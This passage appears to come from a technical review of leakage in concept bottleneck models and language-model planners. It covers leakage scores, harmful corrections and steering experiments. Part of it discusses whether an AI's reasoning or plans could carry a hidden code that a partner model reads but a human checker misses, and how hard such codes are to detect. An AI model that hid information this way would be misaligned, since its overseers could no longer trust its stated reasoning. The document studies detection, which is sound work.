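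These tests confirm that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text means the same to the model as it does to a person. To test this, Viteri and colleagues gave reasoning by Llama, the model they had trained, to Mistral, Phi and the much older GPT-2. As training improved the reasoning for Llama, it also became more useful to the other models in predicting the answer. This is good evidence that a private code isn't the main carrier of information, since GPT-2 is too weak to decipher anything elaborate. The reasoning could still contain a small hidden part beside the readable one. The same result would also appear if the reasoning simply ended with the answer, whether or not the earlier steps played any role. Viteri and colleagues don't claim that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The model could work out the answer while processing the question and write a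 justification afterwards.

Viteri and colleagues also tried continuous text, which is closer to a plan for an essay. The model saw 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote 50 tokens of its own, and then predicted the article's next 100 tokens from those 50 alone. Damaging the 50 tokens again hurt this model's predictions more than those of a model that could still see the article. The researchers regard the short length as a bottleneck in its own right, but the bit counts suggest it isn't a strict one. At 3.6 bits per token, 200 tokens of Wikipedia take about 710 bits, while 50 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold 780, enough to encode the whole passage. Fifty tokens of ordinary prose hold only about 180 bits, so the length is a real limit only while the model keeps writing ordinary prose, which depends on the penalty.

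The accuracy figures come from questions with short answers, where a few lines of reasoning can contain everything needed. For a long report, the planner would have to include every fact, name and number the report uses, or the writer would have to invent them. Checking such a complete plan may take as long as checking the report.

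## Whether leakage can be measured well enough to certify a plan

If checking a plan takes as long as checking the text written from it, a developer might prefer to test the planner once and publish a leakage score. The score could certify the planner only if it showed that the plans carry no more than an acceptable amount of extra information. Researchers have proposed several leakage scores, all for classifiers.

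### Scoring each concept and each pair

Parisini and colleagues turn concept-task and inter-concept leakage into numbers that are meant to lie between 0 and 1. For concept i, the concept-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

This is the concept-task leakage as a share of the total uncertainty about the output. A negative difference usually means that g predicts the concept badly, so it counts as zero. The inter-concept leakage score for concepts i and j is

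ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over all pairs.

This example returns to the first restaurant model, where half of all reviews complain about the food and half about the service, but here the food score leaks imperfectly. Every review that complains about the food gets 0.9. Of the reviews that complain only about the service, 80% get 0.4 and the rest get 0.1. Of the reviews with no complaint, 20% get 0.4 and the rest get 0.1. The table gives each combination as a share of all reviews.

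| Food score | Needs an answer | Needs no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Without the score, the uncertainty about Y is 0.811 bits. A score of 0.9 removes all of it. Either of the other scores leaves an 80–20 split, which is 0.722 bits of uncertainty. Half the reviews get one of those other scores, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.361 bits, and the food score carries 0.811 − 0.361 = 0.450 bits about the output. The true food label carries 0.311 bits, which gives a CTL of (0.450 − 0.311) / 0.811 = 0.17.

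If the service score is exact, the food score also carries 0.139 bits about it. The two scores have entropies of 1.5 bits and 1 bit, and the true labels are independent, so the ICL is 0.139 / √1.5 = 0.11.

The exact service score has a CTL of zero, so the model's average CTL is only 0.09. When a model has more concepts, each one affects the average less. In a bird model with 112 concepts, one concept that leaked the whole answer would raise the average by less than 0.01. Parisini and colleagues also report a score for each concept, and certifying a plan would require the highest of these as well as the average.

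Nobody knows the exact probabilities for a real model, so Parisini and colleagues estimate the information from test examples. They use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger method, which relies on the distances between each example and its nearest neighbours, in their case three. The ICL formula guarantees a value between 0 and 1 only for discrete scores, because the entropy of a continuous score depends on its scale and can be negative.

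### What the scores predict

The best evidence for CTL and ICL comes from pairs of models that look equally good by ordinary measures. In one pair, trained on pictures of coloured shapes, both models had perfect concept and output accuracy. When Parisini and colleagues replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, one model's output accuracy stayed at 100%, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model had been trained with a λ ten times smaller, and its CTL and ICL scores were both higher.

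They then trained dozens of models on each of eight tasks and compared the scores with the accuracy lost in this way. The table gives the correlations. The last column is for an older measure, the oracle impurity score, which is computed by training small networks to predict each true concept from the other predicted concepts.

| Task | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six artificial tasks | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
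| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a higher correlation than the older measure on all eight tasks, and ICL did on five. But a correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation between the bird models, and one of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between the skin models. The scores are useful for choosing between designs, but they don't reliably predict how a particular model will behave.

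Parisini and colleagues also use the scores mainly for comparisons. They conclude that one model leaks more than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is higher and the other is about the same. This rule doesn't cover cases where the two scores disagree, and it sets no threshold below which a model is safe.

The comparisons did help identify causes. Besides incomplete concept lists and an output predictor f that is too simple, Parisini and colleagues found two others. One is weak training on the concepts. Raising λ reduced leakage, but never to zero, and values above about 10 sometimes increased leakage again or stopped the model from learning the task. The other is a concept representation that can carry more information than the concept needs. For yes-or-no concepts, models that passed on raw scores leaked more than models that converted them to values between 0 and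 1, even at the best λ.

### Comparing two classifiers

Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage across all the concepts together, as I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C). They train one classifier to predict the output Y from the true concepts C, and another to predict it from both C and the predicted concepts Ĉ. Each classifier's average loss, where the loss is −ln p and p is the probability it assigns to the correct output, estimates the corresponding entropy. Subtracting the second classifier's average loss from the first's gives the estimated leakage.

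Measuring the concepts together can reveal codes that CTL and ICL miss. Suppose the correct output is "yes" half the time, and g shifts two of its scores slightly, in the same direction for "yes" and in opposite directions for "no". The first score moves up half the time, whatever the output. Neither shift alone carries information about the output or the other shift, so CTL and ICL are both zero, yet f can determine the output by comparing the two shifts.

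The estimate depends heavily on the classifiers. Suppose the restaurant's list contains only the food concept. The true label leaves 0.500 bits of uncertainty and the leaky score leaves 0.361, so the correct leakage is 0.139 bits. Now suppose the second classifier learns the right pattern but assigns 99% probability to guesses that are right only 80% of the time. Its average error is then 0.67 bits, and the estimated leakage is −0.17 bits, even though leakage cannot be negative. A poor first classifier raises the estimate instead and makes a clean model look leaky.

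Makonnen and colleagues adjusted the classifiers' confidence to reduce this problem, but some estimates were still negative. They tested the method on artificial data, where they controlled how many input features affected the predicted concepts but not the true ones. As this number fell, the estimated leakage usually fell too. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable results. Random forests often gave negative estimates, or small ones that hardly changed with the real amount of leakage. A developer could therefore make the same model appear to leak much less by choosing a different classifier.

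These tests also checked only whether the estimate moved in the right direction. They did not compare it with the correct number of bits, which a certificate would need.

### Starting with the least relevant concepts

Debole and colleagues test for leakage without estimating mutual information. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the output, starting with the weakest. They then train two linear classifiers, one on the true values and one on the predicted values, to predict the output from the first concept, then from the first two, and so on. The least relevant concepts should be nearly useless, so if the predicted values work much better than the true ones, they must contain extra information.

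Debole and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of both missed cases and false alarms. If gap_ℓ is the F1 score from the first ℓ predicted concepts minus the F1 score from the same true concepts, then for k concepts

LEAK = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k × Z)

where Z is one minus the average F1 score from the true concepts. Dividing by Z sets the maximum at 1.

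For an ordinary concept model that classified celebrity photographs as male or female, LEAK was 0.41. It was 0.92 for the design by Srivastava and colleagues, which uses concept labels from an image-recognition model. On pictures of coloured shapes, the same design had a LEAK of 0.06, but it barely predicted the output. A low score can therefore mean either that the concepts are free of unintended information or that they contain very little useful information.

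LEAK also appears to have missed leakage in the bird results. A model trained on CLIP's similarity scores identified species about as well as the ordinary concept model, with F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.69, but its concept predictions were far worse, at 0.25 against 0.91 on Debole and colleagues' scale. Its concept predictions must therefore have carried a lot of information about the species besides the listed concepts, yet its LEAK was 0.01, lower than the ordinary model's 0.10. This is probably because the true bird concepts already identify the species almost perfectly, so the predicted ones have little room to do better.

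CTL has a similar weakness, because it also subtracts the information in the true concept. A score can lose information about its own concept, gain the same amount about something else, and still have a CTL of zero. In the extreme case, the restaurant model could swap its two concepts, so that the food score reports service complaints and the service score reports food complaints. Each score still carries 0.311 bits about the output, as it should, and the two are independent. CTL, ICL, LEAK and Makonnen and colleagues' measure are all zero, although the food label is wrong for half the reviews. A leakage score is therefore hard to interpret without the concept accuracy.

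### Training a model to lower its score

A developer can also train a model to have a low leakage score. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) does this with f-CBM, a classifier that reads text, or text and pictures. In the main example, f-CBM sorts illustrated news articles into sport, music, food and technology. Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed the concepts, and other models labelled each article by similarity.

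For each concept, they add a penalty to the training objective:

L_leak = ([I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))²

This is CTL squared, except that it also penalises a score for carrying too little information about the output. To estimate the information, Moreau and colleagues replace each observed value with a small bell curve and add up the curves. The sum is a smooth distribution, so it is possible to calculate during training how a small change in a concept score would affect the penalty.

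They also replace an ordinary linear f, which multiplies each concept by a fixed weight, with one that learns a curve for each concept, so that a concept's effect can level off at high values. The table shows how each change affected the news model. The rows start from different values, apparently because each row averages over models with and without the other change.

| Change | Concept-task leakage | Concept error |
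|---|---|---|
| Curves instead of fixed weights | 0.208 → 0.145 | 0.220 → 0.107 |
| Leakage penalty | 0.279 → 0.075 | 0.170 → 0.158 |

Output accuracy stayed at about 98% throughout. The curves halved the concept error, which fits Parisini and colleagues' finding that a model leaks more when f is too simple. The penalty reduced leakage much more than the curves did. It also reduced inter-concept leakage, even though it targets only information about the output.

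The concept "athletic performance" illustrates the change. Early in training, its scores differed clearly between articles about food, music and technology, although none of these topics has much to do with athletics. Later, the three groups of scores nearly merged. The concept predictions also improved during training, so the penalty may not be the only cause. Corrections provide better evidence. Of four designs, only f-CBM became consistently more accurate as the researchers replaced predicted concepts with their labels.

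Even so, training against a score makes it less trustworthy as a certificate. The penalty and the reported leakage are nearly the same quantity, and training may move the extra information into a form the estimator can't detect. With 1,000 examples, the bell curves blur each score over about a quarter of its standard deviation. f could still learn to use a code built on much smaller differences, which would hardly affect the penalty. The penalty also treats each concept separately, so it wouldn't prevent the code with two matching shifts. A developer who trains with one estimator should at least test with a different one.

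### A near-zero score with an open bypass

A model can also get a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on artificial pictures of robots. Each robot is one of two types, depending on features such as the shape of its head and feet.

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
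| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model appears to have almost no leakage, but it doesn't use its concept scores to predict the robot's type until someone corrects a concept. Before then, it predicts the type directly from the image, so the scores don't need to carry extra information.

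Skirzyński and colleagues trained each design only once for this table, so the differences between the other three may be partly due to chance, but more runs wouldn't fix the problem with the energy-based model. CTL and ICL are calculated from the predicted concepts, the true concepts and the correct output, without the model's own output, Ŷ. The measures from Makonnen and colleagues and from Debole and colleagues also leave out Ŷ. A leakage score calculated without Ŷ can't reveal a bypass, because it would stay the same even if a developer deleted f or replaced it with a random guess.

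Another test by Skirzyński and colleagues can detect whether a model's output depends on anything besides the yes-or-no values of its concepts. They "corrected" each model with its own predictions, rounded to yes or no. This leaves the yes-or-no values unchanged, so a model that used only those values should perform exactly as before. On the robots where they intervened, with concepts that human annotators might have listed, the energy-based model lost 6 points of accuracy and the concept embedding model lost 18. With lists from automatic methods, the energy-based model lost 40 to 45 points. A loss shows that the output depended on something else, which could be either a bypass or extra information in the concepts.

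With a planner and a writer, a developer can test more directly for a bypass by keeping the plan fixed and changing the customer's email. A language model gives a probability to every token it might write, so the developer can calculate how much more likely a reply becomes when the writer sees the original email instead of another one with the same plan. If half the customers are rude, and the writer always sends them a colder apology from the same plan, the email gives one bit of information about the reply beyond what the plan gives. A bypass is easier to measure than leakage in the plan itself because the developer controls what the writer receives.

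### From one answer to a whole text

None of these five groups calculated a leakage score for a model that writes text. Moreau and colleagues tested f-CBM on two text-only datasets, but the task was still classification. Several things change when the output is text rather than a category.

The first difficulty is choosing Y. If Y is the whole text, its uncertainty is so large that the scores become meaningless. At the earlier estimate of 3.6 bits per token, a 500-token letter has about 1,800 bits of uncertainty. A plan that secretly revealed the customer's gender through one extra bit would have a CTL of about 0.0006, lower than the energy-based robot model's. If Y is the next token, there is a separate score for every position, and the earlier words already supply much of the information. A more practical choice is a specific fact, such as the customer's gender or tone. The developer can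 then test whether the plan predicts that fact better than its stated meaning does, but this test doesn't cover facts that nobody chose to check.

Plans can also have too many dimensions for the estimators. Parisini and colleagues did not calculate CTL for concept embeddings because the estimation error depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting an estimate for a yes-or-no label from one for a list of 16 numbers would mix real leakage with this error. They compared embeddings only with each other, and found that the better an embedding represented its own concept, the more information it contained about the other concepts. In two of the five tasks, the embedding for a concept's true value carried more information about the output than the embedding for its false value. The number of concept pairs can also be too large, since calculating the average ICL for a model with 33,000 concepts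 would take about 544 million estimates.

Language models also usually get their concept labels from another model, which makes the comparison with "true" concepts doubtful. Debole and colleagues compared such labels with human annotators' labels. For birds, the best labelling model had a precision of 0.97 (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of the right labels it found). For celebrity photographs, the best figures were 0.69 and 0.67, and for coloured shapes they were about 0.3.

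Label errors can raise or lower the measured leakage. Suppose a language model labels the restaurant reviews and gets the food label wrong 20% of the time. These labels carry 0.09 bits about the output instead of 0.31. A food score that is correct for every review then gets a CTL of 0.27, higher than the leaky score in the first table. Suppose instead that the model marks every review that needs an answer as a food complaint. The labels then carry all the information about the output, so CTL is zero whatever the food score contains. The "corrected" labels in Sun and colleagues' Yelp classifier could hide leakage in the same way, though to a lesser degree.

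Finally, an estimate covers only what the chosen method can find. Debole and colleagues note that a linear classifier can miss leakage that a non-linear one would find. A stronger classifier helps, but the writer may still read something that the classifier can't, because the writer learned the code together with the planner. Rare codes are also hard to find. If a planner uses a code in only 1 of every 10,000 emails, there is a 90% chance that a test on 1,000 emails will include no examples of it.

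A certificate needs an upper limit on leakage, but these tests mostly find only part of the leakage. A high score is good evidence of a problem if the labels are reliable, but a low score is weak evidence that there isn't one. Restricting the plan to a fixed menu of headings gives a more secure limit, because that limit doesn't depend on finding a hidden code. The developer still has to check that the headings are true and that the writer has no other source of information.

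## Whether hidden information spoils correction and steering

A developer who can't measure leakage reliably can still edit a concept and see how the output changes. If a unit carries only its concept, and the output predictor f uses it as labelled, replacing a wrong value with the true one should usually improve the output. Confirming a value already right should change nothing. Edits therefore test how a model uses its concepts, which the leakage scores can't do because they leave out the model's output.

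If f relies on leaked information, a correct edit can make its prediction worse by erasing that information. Take the earlier model that predicts from a single service score whether a customer wants a refund. Reviews with two angry phrases get 0.70, reviews with four get 0.95, and f predicts a refund above 0.8. A manager reads a review with two angry phrases, agrees that it complains about the service, and sets the score to 1. This edit only confirms the model's own label, but it makes f wrongly predict that the customer wants a refund. This kind of loss probably explains why accuracy fell by 67 percentage points in one of Parisini and colleagues' models when they gave every concept its true value.

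In a model with a bypass, editing a concept leaves the hidden information in place, but that information may no longer fit the corrected concept.

### A voucher that gets worse

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that his two conditions for benign leakage don't prevent harmful corrections. They can construct models that satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, but in which correcting a concept does arbitrarily large harm.

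This example adapts their construction to restaurant reviews. A chain sends a €10 voucher to customers who complain about the service, €50 to customers who were overcharged, and €60 to those with both problems. Each problem occurs in half of all reviews, independently of the other. Only the service complaint is on the concept list, and the concept predictor g gets it wrong in 1% of reviews. The model also has one unnamed unit, which is 0 if the predicted service label and the overcharge match (both yes or both no) and 1 if they differ. By comparing this unit with the predicted label, f can always determine whether the customer was overcharged.

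Now take a customer who complains about the service but was not overcharged. This customer should get €10. Suppose g fails to detect the complaint and predicts "no" for the service label. There was no overcharge either, so the unnamed unit is 0 and the customer gets nothing, which is €10 too little. A manager then corrects the service label to "yes". The unnamed unit is still 0, so f treats the overcharge as matching the new label and sends €60, which is €50 too much.

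The same thing happens in every review that g got wrong. Correcting the label raises the average squared error from 1 to 25, and would raise the error to 2,500 if the voucher for overcharging were €500. Localisation still holds, because the service unit adds one bit about the voucher to what the unnamed unit provides, the same amount that the true label provides alone. Sufficiency requires the unnamed unit to supply one bit beyond the true label, but it supplies only 0.92. This shortfall approaches zero as g becomes more accurate.

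A model would be safe if its unnamed unit just recorded whether the customer was overcharged, because correcting the service label would then always fix the voucher. This model satisfies sufficiency exactly but misses localisation by 0.08 bits, the same amount by which the harmful model misses sufficiency. A developer therefore can't tell from the two conditions which of these models is safe to correct.

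The theorem is about the size of the errors rather than their number, since the chain sends the wrong voucher in 1% of cases both before and after the corrections. The theorem is also a stronger objection to the two conditions than to L_int, the training term that rewards good outputs when every concept has its true value. The harmful model has only one concept, so L_int would penalise it for this mistake. When a model has many concepts, L_int doesn't cover the usual case, in which people correct only some of them.

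### Fifty corrections in random order

To study partial corrections, Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average output error after someone has given the concepts in S their true values, and R(∅) is the average error with no corrections. A positive η means that the corrections made the model worse.

They tested this on the bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 concepts. For each list, they trained hybrid models with 32 unnamed units, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. The output error was again −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct species.

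Without L_int, correcting all fifty concepts raised the average error by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the error by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

Their remedy is another training term, which penalises single corrections that do harm:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))]

Here S is the set of concepts already corrected, i is the next one, and ℓ is the output error for one example. The term is zero if the extra correction lowers the error or leaves it unchanged. For each batch of training examples, the method samples five corrections at random. The term can change f and the unnamed units, but Verghese and colleagues stop it from changing the concept predictions. Otherwise, training might make those predictions less accurate so that correcting them appears to help more.

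| Training | Largest harm from a partial correction | Orders with a harmful state | Species accuracy | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_int | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% | 0.156 |
| L_int and L_mono | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% | 0.146 |

The models without either term had an accuracy of 77.94% and a concept error of 0.141. Making corrections safer therefore barely reduced species accuracy, though it made the concept predictions slightly worse.

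The 91.2% figure makes the harm look worse than it is, because Verghese and colleagues count a state as harmful if the average error rises by more than 0.00000001. An increase of 0.0054 means the typical probability given to the right species fell by about half a percent. But these are averages over the whole test set, so small improvements on many pictures could hide large harm to a few.

The benefit of corrections is just as small. With L_int, correcting fifty concepts raised the typical probability of the right species by only about 0.2%. If a model ignored its concepts completely, correcting them in any order would do no harm, but it would also be useless. Low harm is therefore a good sign only if corrections also help. Espinosa Zarlenga's own bird model, which he trained with a larger weight on L_int, gained more from corrections than these models did.

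In experiments on artificial data, Verghese and colleagues linked the harm to incomplete concept lists by testing every combination of five concepts in every order. With neither L_int nor L_mono, 84% of the orders were harmful. Harmful orders became more common as the output depended more on concepts missing from the list. Using both terms reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7% compared with L_int alone. L_mono was less effective than L_int at making full correction safe, so a developer needs both.

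About half of the orders on the bird pictures still included a harmful state. Training also covers very little of what a user might do. Fifty concepts allow about 28 quadrillion single corrections, if each concept is counted once for every set of concepts that could have been corrected before it. Verghese and colleagues drew the corrections at random, while a real user would choose concepts that look wrong or important. They also assumed that every correction was right.

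Some of the harm may not come from leakage. If a person corrects only one of two related concepts, such as fur and scales, the layer may describe an animal unlike any in f's training data. Verghese and colleagues point out that this can happen even with a complete concept list, so removing leakage would not make every partial correction safe.

### Letting the hidden part change too

The voucher went wrong because the correction changed the service label and left the unnamed unit alone. Marcou and colleagues instead let a correction change the unnamed units as well. Their model treats the raw scores of the concepts and the unnamed units as jointly normally distributed, and learns how they vary together for each input. When a person corrects the concepts, the expected scores of the unnamed units become

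μᵣ + Σᵣc Σcc⁻¹ (z − μc)

where μᵣ and μc are the scores predicted for the unnamed units and the concepts, z holds the corrected concept scores, Σcc describes how the concepts vary together, and Σᵣc how the unnamed units vary with them. With one of each, suppose their covariance is half the concept's variance. Raising the concept's score by 2 then raises the expected score of the unnamed unit by 1.

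In the voucher example, whenever the manager switches the service label, the unnamed unit should switch too, in the same direction as the label if the customer was not overcharged and in the opposite direction otherwise. A model that estimates the relationship between label and unit separately for each review could in principle learn this. Marcou and colleagues report that corrections remain effective in their model on pictures of birds and other animals, and that the model predicts better than the alternatives when the concept list is incomplete.

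The disadvantage is that the person no longer controls what a correction does. A manager who changes one service label also changes unnamed units, by an amount that depends on the relationship the model has learned between the label and those units. The update will be wrong if that relationship is wrong.

### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Corrections matter most when a model's input is unlike its training data. A radiologist may still recognise a bone spur in a noisy x-ray that the model misreads. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that leaky models respond badly to corrections on such inputs.

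They compared ordinary concept models with concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers that depends on the input. On familiar bird pictures, the embedding model was more accurate. They then added random noise to the pictures. Even after they corrected every concept, the embedding model was much less accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, while the ordinary model was equally accurate on both.

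In the ordinary model, correcting a concept sets its unit to a fixed value. Once every unit is corrected, f receives the same numbers for a noisy picture as for a clean one with the same concepts. In the embedding model, the numbers f receives still come from the noisy picture, even after every concept is corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, because the information that improved accuracy on familiar pictures now causes f to make errors, and a person can't remove it by correcting concepts.

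One proposed minimum standard for any concept model is that, after a person has corrected some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those concepts. This seems reasonable, since a model that falls below the standard would be more accurate if it discarded everything except the corrections.

To get closer to this standard, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed MixCEM, which splits each embedding into a fixed part and a part that depends on the input:

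cᵢ = c̄ᵢ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ(x)

The fixed part c̄ᵢ is the same for every input, rᵢ(x) carries the leaked information, and H(p̂ᵢ) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. The model has one such embedding for "yes" and another for "no". About 92% of rᵢ(x) gets through when the predicted probability is 0.99, 53% when it is 0.9, and none when it is 0.5. Concept predictions for the noisy pictures were more uncertain, so the model uses less of the leaked information for them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the model was more accurate than strong alternatives on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections.

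This protection depends on the model being uncertain when it should be. Suppose the restaurant chain opens in a country where customers phrase complaints very politely. The concept predictor g might confidently classify their reviews as praise, and the leaked information would then pass through almost in full. Adjusting the model's confidence after training, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do, helps if the adjusted confidence is still accurate on the new reviews.

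None of these experiments used a model that writes text. For language models, the evidence comes mostly from steering, in which a person sets a concept to a chosen value to change what the model writes, whether or not the original value was wrong.

### Turning a concept up

Sun and colleagues tested steering in their version of Llama 3 8B, which has unnamed units beside its concept units. They set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen concept's class. The "extra training" in the table removes information about the concepts from the unnamed units. The "Chance" column gives the success rate expected if the setting had no effect.

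| Training texts | Chance | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News, 4 classes | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 classes | 7% | 21% | 76% |

Without the extra training, the concept units for encyclopedia entries recognised the right class 99% of the time but produced it on demand only 21%. This is good evidence that information in the unnamed units can stop a concept from having its intended effect.

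Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with one unit for harmless answers and another for toxic ones. Steering succeeded in about 91% of cases. This is useful for reducing toxic output, but a company relying on the unit to block dangerous instructions would need to know what happened in the other 9%.

Steerling-8B from Guide Labs has a much longer list of about 33,000 named concepts. Each concept has a direction, a list of numbers that the model normally adds to its internal state when the concept is present. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) amplify a concept by adding its direction at several layers before the concept layer. They scale the direction so that its largest direct effect on any word's score is the same for every concept.

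They tried this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
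| Concept amplified | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Concept amplified, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Amplifying a concept has a stronger effect than asking for it in the prompt, but it also makes the writing worse. Even after further training, the combined score was no better than the earlier model's score with a simple description in the prompt.

Before the further training, roughly a third of the concept units did not respond to steering, staying near zero however strongly Madsen and colleagues added the concept's direction. They associate this problem with less frequent concepts. They therefore included short phases of steering practice in the further training, in which they added a concept's direction and rewarded the model for activating the matching unit and for using words that are unusually common in passages about the concept. In a smaller comparison, the practice raised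 quality from 0.99 to 1.14, but the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24.

Such training partly teaches the model to respond to steering. A good steering score shows that the model responds to an added direction, but it is weaker evidence that the concept plays the same role when the model writes normally.

### Why steering doesn't show that the list is complete

A steering test changes a concept and checks whether the text changes. It can't replace the earlier test for a bypass, which holds the concepts fixed and changes the input. For example, turning up an "apology" unit in a company's email model may add an apology to every reply, while rude customers still get colder replies.

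Steerling-8B has routes of this kind. Besides its named concepts, it has concepts it learned without labels and a residual for whatever neither group captures. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the named and unlabelled concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the model's word scores, and the residual for the rest. They considered removing the residual but kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it. So the named concepts were not enough for this model, however well they steer the text.

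The steering method also makes it hard to tell whether an effect came through the named concept. Madsen and colleagues add the direction before the concept layer, so it can change the unlabelled concepts and the residual as well as the named unit. A text can therefore become more about gardening even if the "gardening" unit contributes little. To test the unit itself, a developer would have to change that unit alone.

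### What a suppression test would have to show

Suppressing a concept is a harder test than amplifying it, because suppression works only if every route from the concept to the text is closed, while one sufficiently strong route is enough for amplification.

To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues subtract its direction from the internal state and also lower the scores of words associated with it:

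new score of word v = old score − s × max(0, W_v · e_c)

Here e_c is the concept's direction, W_v is the list of numbers that the final layer uses to score word v, and s sets the strength. The product of e_c and W_v is positive for words that the concept makes more likely. Without the max, the subtraction would also raise the scores of words that the concept makes less likely. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed a concept about academic publishing without the max, the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints" rose.

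Lowering the final word scores is a sensible way to keep a subject out of a text. It is less useful as a test of the concept layer, because it hides the concept whatever route the concept took through the model. The model may also express the same idea in words that the formula doesn't affect.

Sun and colleagues came closer to a real test when they switched off only the "overpriced" unit in their Yelp classifier. Most of the reviews that then flipped from negative to positive complained about prices. But this doesn't show whether such complaints still affected the scores of reviews that did not flip. Another of the 248 concept units, perhaps one for poor value, could carry much of the same information. A developer could check this with pairs of reviews that differ only in a complaint about the price. If switching off the unit removes the effect of such complaints, both reviews in a pair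 should get the same score.

The same approach works for a model that writes. Suppose the company's email model has a unit for "the customer is rude". A developer could write a polite and a rude version of each of 100 emails, switch off the unit, and have the model answer all 200. A judge then sees each pair of replies and guesses which one answered the rude email. If the judge is right for about 50 of the 100 pairs, the replies probably no longer reflect the customer's tone in a way the judge can notice. If the judge is right for 80, the tone is still affecting the replies, through another concept's unit or by some other route.

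The developer would also need to run the test with the unit left on, because if the judge already does no better than chance, the developer can't learn anything from switching it off. Switching off an unrelated unit would show whether any edit of this size has the same effect, and a quality check would catch replies that look alike only because they have all become vague. A clear pass would still apply only to tone.
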